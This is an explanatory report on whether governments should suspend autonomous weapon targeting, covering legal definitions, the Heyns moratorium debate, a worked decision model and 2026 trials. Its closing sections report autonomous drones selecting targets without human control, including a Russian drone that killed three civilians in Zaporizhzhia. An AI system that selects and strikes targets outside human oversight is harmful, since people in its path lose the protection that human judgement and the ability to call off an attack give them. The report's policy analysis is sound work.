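# Suspending autonomous targeting until the rules for its use are settled

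## What does it mean to suspend an autonomous targeting capability?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, and developers are adding the same function to drones that search a battlefield for targets. Governments disagree about whether the existing law of war is enough to control these weapons. They have discussed the question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties, but have not agreed on binding rules.

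Suspending an autonomous targeting capability means temporarily stopping its development, fielding or use in a way that the state can reverse. The purpose is often to allow time to write rules for its use, covering targets, places, times, supervision and testing. The government then either brings the capability back under those rules or gives it up. How much a suspension achieves depends on exactly what it stops, and the options are easiest to see by following one weapon through one attack.

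### The stages of an attack

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired. Suppose an artillery unit launches one to find tanks behind the enemy's front line.

In every version of the weapon, a person decides to launch the munition, chooses the area, and sets how long it may fly and what it should look for. The munition then searches, flying a pattern over the area while its camera or other sensor scans the ground. In detection, software picks out something that differs from the background, such as a warm shape on a road. In classification, the software compares that shape with a stored pattern, called the "target profile", and labels it a tank. Selection is the choice of that particular tank as the target.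 In the strike, the munition dives and explodes.

The argument over autonomy is mostly about how targets are selected and struck. With some weapons, an operator watches video over a datalink, authorises the attack and can still call it off if the situation on the ground changes. Manufacturers advertise most models this way, according to Bode and Watts. With others, the operator only supervises, and the munition attacks unless the operator stops it. In a third group of cases, no one controls the attack, because the enemy has jammed the link or because the designers never meant anyone to take part after launch. Analysts often put the Israeli Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars, in this last group, though it remains unclear whether any force has fielded it in an autonomous mode. Bode and Watts stress how little public data there is on the control operators really exercise, and warn that approving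 a target the software has already designated can be only nominal control.

### Where the definitions draw the line

Three kinds of software can serve this munition, and public debate often confuses them. Terminal guidance steers it in its last seconds to a tank the operator has already chosen, so that it still hits if the radio link fails. Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones of roughly this type in June 2026, according to Outlook India: the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command, and the system completes the interception. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, on the operator's screen or at a headquarters, while a person formally decides to attack. The munition is an autonomous weapon system only if it both selects and strikes a target with no human step after activation.

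The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, draws the line in the same place. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to sensor data and a generalised target profile. This excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target and software that aids a human decision. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and landmines meet it. The ICRC (2026) has since explained that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

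The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it, since the strike happens if the operator does nothing. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it includes terminal guidance in this category. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the popular names: "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for full autonomy.

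The definitions differ in borderline cases, so the scope of a suspension would depend on which one it used. The department's directive excludes mines. A harder case is a munition that an operator sends at a particular column of tanks and that then selects which tank to hit. The department can count a particular tank formation as a specific target group, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording it looks autonomous, or close to it, because a sensor and a target profile determine which tank it hits. A government that suspended "autonomous weapons" under the department's definition would leave this munition in service.

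The department also treats some homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets. The category of these munitions depends on how soldiers use them, so it can't be determined by inspecting the hardware.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the munition in every version.

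- Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Whoever launches the munition in autonomous mode must therefore ensure that anything matching its profile in the search area will be a lawful target at the moment of the strike, which is far easier for a tank than for a utility truck of the kind that fleeing civilians also drive.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The person launching has to weigh the two without knowing whether the tank will be standing in a field or beside a block of flats.
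- Precaution obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to limit civilian harm and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An operator with a working datalink can do the last of these after launch; an operator without one cannot.
- The weapons review, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, comes before any of this. A state that develops or buys the munition must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

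The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon legally begins at activation, because that is the last moment at which a human can make these judgements. On this reading, the user must foresee every strike the weapon might carry out across its entire search area and flight. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an "attack". If its reading is right, a launch is lawful only if the search area is small and the flight time short, and rules of use would consist largely of limits like these.

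### Forms of restraint

Governments can hold the munition back in several ways, which differ mainly in what they leave running.

| Form | What stops | What can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium (a declared suspension) | Whatever the declaration names: use, fielding or development | Anything it leaves out, often research and testing |
| Delayed purchase | The order for the weapon | Research, trials, preparatory training, the manufacturer's sales to other states |
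| Mode restriction | One automatic function, such as selection without an operator | The weapon itself under human selection, and further work on the disabled function |
| Approval requirement | Formal development or fielding, until named officials approve | Early research, and everything else once they approve |
| Permanent ban | The prohibited weapon, for good | Related weapons outside the wording |

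A moratorium is a suspension in the full sense, and so is a mode restriction if it is temporary. A government that delays a purchase has nothing to switch off, since its forces never had the weapon. An approval requirement may stop nothing if officials approve whatever reaches them. The US procedure is an approval requirement under which senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. US policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, although news reports have sometimes described the procedure as a prohibition.

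The scope of a suspension depends heavily on its wording. The Department of Defense defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, and its definition excludes testing, exercises and experiments. A halt on fielding would therefore still let a unit fly the munition in autonomous mode over a test range. The department also handles foreign sales through a separate process, so a government could bar its own forces from using a mode and still export it unless the order also covered exports.

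Permanent bans also have gaps, usually deliberate ones. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers for use against equipment. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC considers the most successful bans to be those that states adopted before the weapon reached the battlefield, when no army had to give up anything it already had. It is too late to do this for autonomous weapons as a whole, because ships and vehicles already carry defensive ones, but it may still be possible for particular kinds.

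### Why software makes this unusual

The munition's autonomous mode is software, so engineers can disable it on every aircraft in the store with one update and restore it with another. The aircraft looks the same throughout, unlike a halted warship, whose half-built hull a satellite can photograph in the yard. American policy requires something close to this flexibility. Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions, and tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A pause is therefore easy to begin and end, and a commander under pressure could end it overnight.

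Software updates can also require a new legal review. The ICRC holds that a state that reviewed a munition as a weapon with human target selection must review it again if new software changes how it selects or engages targets. The Department of Defense similarly requires a new senior review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially. If a machine-learning system keeps learning in use, its targeting function may change without an update.

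A defence ministry can check which software its own munitions carry, but foreign governments mostly cannot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors had to distinguish the prohibited Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but there is no equivalent for AI systems. Satellites and other remote monitoring have little ability to detect software-level violations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which covers AI development and data centres, not weapons.

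Chips that attest to their own behaviour might one day help verify a suspension. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting them to drones, but a state could stop the checks at any moment, or swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out. The arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond to the other's cheating by doing the same. For now, outsiders may have to wait until they can examine debris, as investigators did after a reported Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

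### What a pause has to specify

Much activity can continue during a "pause," so an order to suspend autonomous targeting means little until it specifies what it covers, which question is unresolved, who will answer that question, and what will end the suspension.

A suspension has to specify which functions it covers (target selection but not navigation, for example), which targets, and which activities, including testing, training and export. Suspending everything that meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon would include the guns that protect ships from missiles. Few governments would accept that, so a workable suspension would probably cover only weapons that roam, or weapons aimed at people.

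The question a suspension is meant to settle must be specific enough to answer, and "Is it safe?" is too broad. Trials can measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank at dusk, in rain or under jamming. Lawyers would need to assess whether a commander can judge proportionality half an hour before a strike. Whether a machine should ever select a human target is an ethical question that test data cannot answer.

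Different questions need different people to answer them. A test agency can report an error rate, and a parliament can decide what a country will tolerate. A state could leave the answer to the Geneva talks, but these run by consensus, so any objector can hold them up. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 and left open whether the resulting instrument will be binding. A pause tied to that decision would last until at least 2028.

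The halt can end on a set date, on a test result, when guidelines are adopted or by a new political decision. If only a date is set, the capability can return before the rules are settled, but if the halt depends only on a condition, that condition may never be met. In 2026 the United States set a deadline for updating its policy on autonomy in weapons but did not impose a halt. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to make the update, a period that ended in September. Two months earlier the Pentagon had approved a targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

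If the capability returns under written rules, someone must also be able to tell whether its users follow them. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the department's own guidelines encourage such monitoring (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

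## Why would a government pause before the rules exist, and when is waiting the better choice?

A government that holds back an autonomous weapon gives up any help the weapon might provide its soldiers in the meantime, so it needs a reason to wait. It may not know how well the weapon works, who would be responsible for a wrongful strike, or whether a machine should choose whom to kill. Public debate over these questions grew quickly from November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a treaty ban and, two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons.

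Over the following months, several people proposed a pause, for nearly opposite purposes. Human Rights Watch wanted time to prepare a permanent ban, while a roboticist with US Army funding wanted time to find out whether a ban would be a mistake.

### The moratorium Heyns proposed

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and an independent expert, asked the UN Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for autonomous weapon systems. Under the proposal in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), the moratorium would cover "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons and would last until states had agreed on an international framework. Meanwhile a panel of experts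 in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics would take stock of the technology, propose a framework and publish its findings within a year.

Heyns's list leaves out research and development. The omission looks deliberate, because he mentions them elsewhere as activities that arms treaties sometimes restrict and says that respect for free scientific study discourages governments from regulating them. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, nevertheless described the proposal as a moratorium on development. The list does include testing, which matters because a state that stops testing also stops finding out whether the weapon works.

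Heyns wanted to act early because he thought control would only get harder. Before a technology exists, people know little about its risks, but once armies have it, its availability and "the power of vested interests" may prevent control. He recalled that governments at first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance and ruled out attacking with them, until the advantage of doing so became too tempting. He told The New York Times that once states had crossed the line it would be "very difficult to go back".

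He also argued that whoever wants to deploy such a weapon should have to show, with "considerable proof", that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances. Heyns thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law of war, but he was more doubtful about one that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

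In 2013 Heyns wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, although he listed some similar weapons, including the Phalanx guns on American warships and the Israeli Harpy. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that for decades most navies have had missile-defence guns that meet his definition. A state that applied his moratorium literally would have had to switch them off, which he does not seem to have intended.

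The premise is weaker still in 2026. In July the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that, in a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after their users switched them to "Terminator mode". If the report is accurate, a pause today would mean some armies giving up something they have already used, which is a harder request than the one Heyns made.

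Heyns's condition for ending the moratorium also looks worse in hindsight. States held their first international debate on autonomous weapons on 30 May 2013, when he presented his report, and they still have no binding rules. A state that had adopted his wording in 2013 would now be in the fourteenth year of its moratorium.

Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium in the same month as Heyns. Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, said that all nations should impose one immediately, "paving the way for a legal ban". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), which Human Rights Watch coordinated, urged states to endorse Heyns's recommendations, the moratorium first among them. Human Rights Watch has kept to its goal of a ban, and argued again for a preemptive one in a 2016 report.

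Human Rights Watch also called the 2012 US directive "the world's first moratorium". It read the directive as allowing the Pentagon, for up to ten years, to develop or use only those fully autonomous systems that deliver non-lethal force, but warned that senior officials could waive the policy and the Pentagon could cancel it. Heyns, too, praised the directive as "a form of moratorium". The directive in fact required approval, which stops a weapon only if officials refuse to sign. The ethicist Wendell Wallach saw the difference at the time, and complained in his January 2013 essay *Terminating the Terminator* that the directive should have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment.

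### The case that existing law is enough

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman set out the opposing view that same spring in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), arguing that the law of war already covers these weapons. They held that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. Each system must pass a legal review, and each use must satisfy distinction and proportionality, so the same weapon might be unlawful in a city and lawful at sea. They also expected automation to advance in small steps, with no obvious point at which a prohibition would begin to apply. Instead of a treaty, they wanted the United States and its allies to develop internal standards, publish as much of their procedure as secrecy allowed, and talk to other states until shared expectations formed.

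The two expected the first such weapons to be easy cases. Some would target only other machines, as missile defences do, and others would operate where there are few civilians, for instance against submarines. Engineers could give the software a hard rule, such as holding fire or asking an operator whenever it detects a person within a set distance of the target, so they would not have to teach it to judge proportionality.

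Most of their essay argues against a permanent ban, but they share Heyns's concern about timing. They reject "wait and see" as shortsighted, warning that once engineers have fixed a design and a government has paid for it, legal review tends to turn into finding a justification. Heyns wanted to stop the weapons while the lawyers worked, whereas the essay proposes that lawyers work alongside the engineers from the start.

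Anderson and Waxman's plan depends on governments being open about what they build. They admit that defence ministries instinctively say little or nothing, and they ask the United States to resist that instinct. They also concede that it is much easier to build an unlawful autonomous weapon than a lawful one, so the least careful states may have theirs first. They take this as a reason for allies to agree on standards quickly, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that standards which spread by example will reach the states that most need them.

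Neither author's position has changed much. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they accepted that good regulation might eventually require a treaty, probably a new CCW protocol, but only after armed forces had spent a long time developing their own practice. The same year, Anderson (2017) asked why states felt such urgency about weapons that were "thus far merely hypothetical" when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which they were already using. The comparison with cyber-weapons may still be fair, but few people would now call autonomous weapons hypothetical.

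### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose an autonomous munition destroys a bus. Nobody can punish the munition, so Heyns considered which people might be held responsible. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it and did nothing to prevent it, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. That rule depends on the subordinate forming plans and the commander being able to foresee them, but an officer may not understand the software well enough to foresee what it will do. Manufacturers and programmers might owe damages under product liability law, but many people build such a weapon and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. The victims would also have to sue from another country, often without money. Heyns concluded that if nobody can be held responsible in any of these ways, the weapon should be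 considered unlawful.

Anderson and Waxman think the concern about accountability puts too much weight on criminal trials. They think the law of war mostly works on armed forces as a whole, through operational planning, rules of engagement and pressure from other states on violators. They add that the value judgements programmers build into a weapon are recorded in code that others can inspect. They say it would be unfortunate to give up real reductions in harm just to guarantee that there is always a person to blame.

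Heyns listed ways to close the accountability gap. A government could name the responsible person before each use, fit recorders and review the footage of every lethal strike, divide responsibility among several people, or amend the rules on command responsibility. A defence ministry could write most of these rules for its own forces without waiting for the talks in Geneva. A pause therefore suits the accountability problem, because someone can draft the missing rule and the pause can end when it takes effect.

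Thirteen years later, many lawyers still think it is unsettled who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) began a series of posts on the question in March, and JURIST's commentary says the law on it "has not caught up". GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, describes accountability as spread unclearly across programmers, commanders and manufacturers, which is much as Heyns left it.

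### Whether a machine should choose

Heyns also argued that even if autonomous weapons complied with the law and provably saved lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, enemy soldiers included. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify deploying them. Part of his reasoning was that someone should have to deliberate and bear the weight of each death. He also cited the complaint that such weapons treat the people they kill like vermin. He added that human soldiers sometimes show mercy beyond what the law demands, which a machine built to meet minimum standards would not do.

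Anderson and Waxman reply that one either accepts this principle or does not. They think the main moral question is whether the weapon reliably behaves to a certain standard, not whether a human or a machine controls it. They expect public feeling to shift as people get used to driverless cars and automatic surgery. They also ask where the wrong begins, since software can contribute more to a lethal decision than the operator does long before the weapon is fully autonomous. By 2017 they had gone further and proposed that the rules reject any built-in preference for humans over machines.

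The question about thresholds is the strongest part of their reply, but trial results are not evidence for or against the principle itself. A parliament that accepts the principle has grounds for a permanent ban, at least on weapons that target people, and needs a pause only while it decides. If it rejects the principle, it should lift any pause based on it, whatever the trial results.

### Lives lost by waiting

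If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, every month of delay means more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the fullest technical case that they might. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he observed that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no fear or anger, and it could avoid the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin connects with the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots came to follow the law of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them, and compared this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies should use precision-guided bombs in cities.

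Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected machines to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations. He therefore opposed a ban as premature but supported Heyns's call for a moratorium, so that the technology would have to meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He told campaigners that a moratorium would serve them better than a ban, though he found it hard to imagine states accepting even that. He later repeated in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that a ban was premature and that using the weapons might become a moral imperative.

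Anderson and Waxman argued in *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, that it is morally wrong not to seek the possible gains from autonomous targeting, and especially harmful to ban research before anyone knows what those gains are. Governments now use the same argument. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 suggested that proper use of AI could protect service members and reduce civilian harm, according to TechBriefly (2026).

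The argument works only if the weapons are more accurate, and the public evidence on error rates is thin. The GIGA paper concludes the opposite about the systems now in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, saying they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. Even more accurate weapons might not reduce total deaths. Heyns pointed out that governments may go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe, so each conflict could kill fewer people while the total across conflicts rose. Anderson and Waxman answer that refusing safer weapons for this reason would hold hostage the soldiers and civilians the weapons might have protected. Neither side offered data on whether safer weapons lead to more wars.

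Some opponents of autonomous weapons have become wary of arguing about accuracy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he had come to see the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". An objection based on errors loses force as the errors become rarer.

### What waiting is worth

Accuracy, unlike dignity, is something a government can learn about before it commits itself. Economists have a way to value that chance to learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land, where the developer cannot undo the choice and does not yet know what the land is worth untouched. It showed that the chance of learning more adds to the value of leaving the land alone for now. Economists call this added value quasi-option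 value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn.

An invented example shows how this applies to a weapon. A defence ministry has a new autonomous munition and is planning for two periods of a year each. It puts the probability that the munition works at 0.7. If it works, each period of use is worth 10, in whatever unit the ministry uses to weigh lives and military gains. If it does not, each period of use costs 20. Going without it is worth 0. The ministry has four options:

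- Deploy now and keep the munition whatever happens. Each period is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so two periods are worth 2.
- Deploy now and withdraw the munition after one period if it proves bad. A good munition earns 20 over two periods and a bad one costs 20 once, so the value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8.
- Wait one period while testing reveals the truth, then deploy only a good munition. The first period is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.
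- Wait one period without learning anything, then deploy anyway. This is worth 1, the average value of a single period.

If the ministry could easily withdraw a bad munition, it should deploy now, because deploying is worth 8 and waiting to test is worth 7. If it could not, deploying is worth only 2, so it should wait and test. Waiting without testing is worth 1, less than deploying in either case. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with tests and waiting without them, 7 − 1 = 6.

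The result changes if a bad munition does more harm or if the country is at war. The table repeats the calculation with a harm of 40 per period, then adds a wartime loss of 6 for ground the army cannot win back after going without the munition in the first period.

| Choice | Harm 20 | Harm 40 | Harm 20, wartime | Harm 40, wartime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, withdraw if bad | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
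| Deploy now, never withdraw | 2 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| Wait and test | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, learn nothing | 1 | 0 | −5 | −6 |

With a harm of 40, waiting and testing is best even if withdrawal is easy. A ministry that waited and learned nothing would do best never to deploy, so that entry is 0. In wartime the ministry should deploy at once in three of the four cases. Waiting is better only when the harm is large and the munition would stay in use regardless. A rival that does not pause makes waiting less attractive, much as war does.

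At a harm of 20, a ministry that can withdraw the munition should wait if it thinks the chance of success is below two thirds, and one that cannot withdraw it should wait unless it thinks the chance is above 80 percent.

### Applying the calculation to real weapons

Engineers can disable a targeting mode with a software update, but only after someone notices that the munition is bad. The American audit of military AI projects found officials who did not know whether anyone would be monitoring for this. An army that isn't monitoring is closer to the second row of the table than the first. Money, habit and a weapon's success also make withdrawal harder. Anderson and Waxman themselves note that legal prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded as states found the weapons useful.

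Testing is rarely as good as the example assumes. If the tests gave the right answer nine times out of ten, waiting would be worth 5.7 instead of 7 at a harm of 20, still well above the 2 for a munition that the ministry could not withdraw. A more serious problem is that some faults may appear only in combat, against an enemy who is jamming and adapting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If a fault can be found only through use, waiting will not reveal it.

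A small field trial may then be the better choice. If the ministry deployed a tenth of its munitions in the first period and this revealed the truth, the plan would be worth 7.1 at a harm of 20 and 6.5 at a harm of 40. Arkin's proposal for a "careful graded introduction" is similar. It assumes that the trial stays small, which Heyns's history of drones gives reason to doubt.

The answer also depends on whose losses the ministry counts. Heyns warned that these weapons would shift the risks of war onto the other side's fighters and civilians. A ministry that gave foreign civilians half the weight of its own citizens might count the harm as 10 instead of 20. Deploying immediately would then beat waiting by 8 to 7, even if the ministry could never withdraw the munition.

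The numbers are invented, but they help to sort real weapons by how much a government would gain from holding them back. A gun that defends a ship against missiles far from land puts few civilians at risk, and its crew can switch it off, so holding it back would gain little. A munition that hunts for people in a town could do great harm before anyone noticed a fault, so the argument for waiting is strong, provided that waiting produces information.

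Heyns's moratorium does poorly by this standard because it would have stopped testing along with use. His expert panel could have clarified the law and ethics, but it would have had no new trials to show whether the weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Wallach's version, a fixed five-year halt on deployment alone, would have let trials continue.

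## What is known about the benefits and the errors?

Waiting is useful only if a government learns something from it, and trials are the obvious way to learn how well an autonomous weapon works. Armed forces have published very few. Two trials from 2026, one in Ukraine and one in Sweden, are described in enough detail to judge their results. Most other public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where investigators take apart fallen drones, and from reporting on software that recommends targets to people.

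### Two trials in 2026

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster, tested drones from seven companies against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on the news site Censor.NET, gives the rules. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect the vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away, then strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company had up to three attempts and passed if it hit twice. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

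The trial gave every company the same scenario and pass mark, which makes it better evidence than a manufacturer's marketing. But the ministry did not say how many hits each company scored or why one failed. It also mentioned no civilian vehicles, decoys or jamming, so the software may never have had to tell one kind of vehicle from another. It is also unclear whether the trial tested autonomous targeting. If the pilot steered towards the vehicle and confirmed the lock, the trial tested terminal guidance, and the ministry's remark that a human decides when to use the technology suggests this was the case.

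The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Launching ten times as many guided drones would produce that increase even with no gain in accuracy. Without the number of launches, the figure shows that Ukraine uses the technology much more but gives little evidence of how well it works.

A Swedish trial tested target selection in January 2026. A small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems supplied the software and BAE Systems Bofors the aircraft, which is part of a programme for cheap loitering munitions. People set the mission's limits and one of them pressed a button to start it. After that nobody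 intervened, although a pilot stood by.

The drone kept its data link throughout, so the flight did not test how it would behave when jammed, and the ability to work under jamming is the main reason to want such a drone. The flight was also a single strike, which BAE Systems Bofors left out of its press release about the three-day event.

### How much a few trials can show

A rule requiring at least two hits in three attempts is lenient. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). One that hits 30 percent of the time passes 22 percent of the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time fails about 10 percent of the time.

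The seven results together are a little more informative. If every company's drone hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6 percent of such trials, so the typical entrant is probably better than that. If the hit rate were 70 percent, six or more would pass about a third of the time. A buyer still learns very little about any particular company.

Rare errors take far more trials to measure than common ones. If a weapon errs with probability e in each trial, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. After n trials without an error, analysts usually rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any error rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Solving (1 − e)³ = 0.05 gives e = 0.63, so three trials without an error rule out only error rates above 63 percent.

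| Trials, all without error | Highest error rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Swedish strike belongs in the first row. Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials with no errors, or 473 if there is one error.

The figures hold only for the conditions of the trial. A drone that recognises a vehicle against snow may not recognise it in a farmyard in summer. A ministry that wanted the 1 percent assurance separately for daylight, dusk, rain and jamming would need about 1,200 error-free trials in total.

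The error rate also depends on whether a trial is one vehicle or one flight. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a military one, and a loitering munition passes 50 civilian vehicles while it searches. If the mistakes are independent, it passes all 50 without a mistake about 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent of flights, it attacks a civilian vehicle unless it finds a real target first. To reduce that to one flight in a hundred, the software could mistake only about one vehicle in 5,000, and a ministry would need about 15,000 error-free encounters to show that it meets that rate.

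Testing on 15,000 encounters is more feasible than it sounds, because engineers can run them on recorded video without launching anything. But recordings are limited because mistakes cluster and because no archive contains disguises an enemy has yet to invent. Software that mistakes one model of farm lorry for a missile launcher, for example, will do so every time that model appears.

The Ukrainian trial measured how well a drone hits vehicles. A drone that excels at this could still be unable to recognise civilians. Testing that ability means filling the range with things the weapon must not attack, such as ambulances, tractors and people surrendering, and counting how often it attacks them. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Swedish account includes such a count.

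### Russia's V2U drone

Before the summer of 2026, the best-documented case of autonomous targeting in combat was the Russian V2U drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but no components through which an operator could control the drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), combines this evidence with reports that V2Us picked their own targets and used visual markings to fly as a group. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that Russia keeps developing it despite civilian casualties.

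Russia's V2U drones seem likely to have selected their own targets. If a drone has no radio, nobody chose its target during the flight, but it could have been flying to fixed coordinates, as older cruise missiles do. The evidence that the drones selected targets comes from their software and behavior. CSIS used open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. This evidence doesn't give an error rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many V2Us flew or what they were meant to hit.

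The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. A year later Russia was sending V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv, according to the Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert Serhii Beskrestnov in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

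### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone, made largely of plywood, with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The standard model needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukraine can jam (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, 2026). Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began testing a version in Zaporizhzhia that flies without an operator or a radio link. On 3 July Beskrestnov wrote that the Russians were now using it "en masse" there (reported in Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). The numbers were still small by the standards of this war, at up to ten a day according to Ukrainian troops quoted in UNIAN's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом*.

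On 6 July Russian operators launched about six of these drones towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front line. None of them transmitted a radio signal. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the software on one drone chose its target on approach, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the station, struck the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

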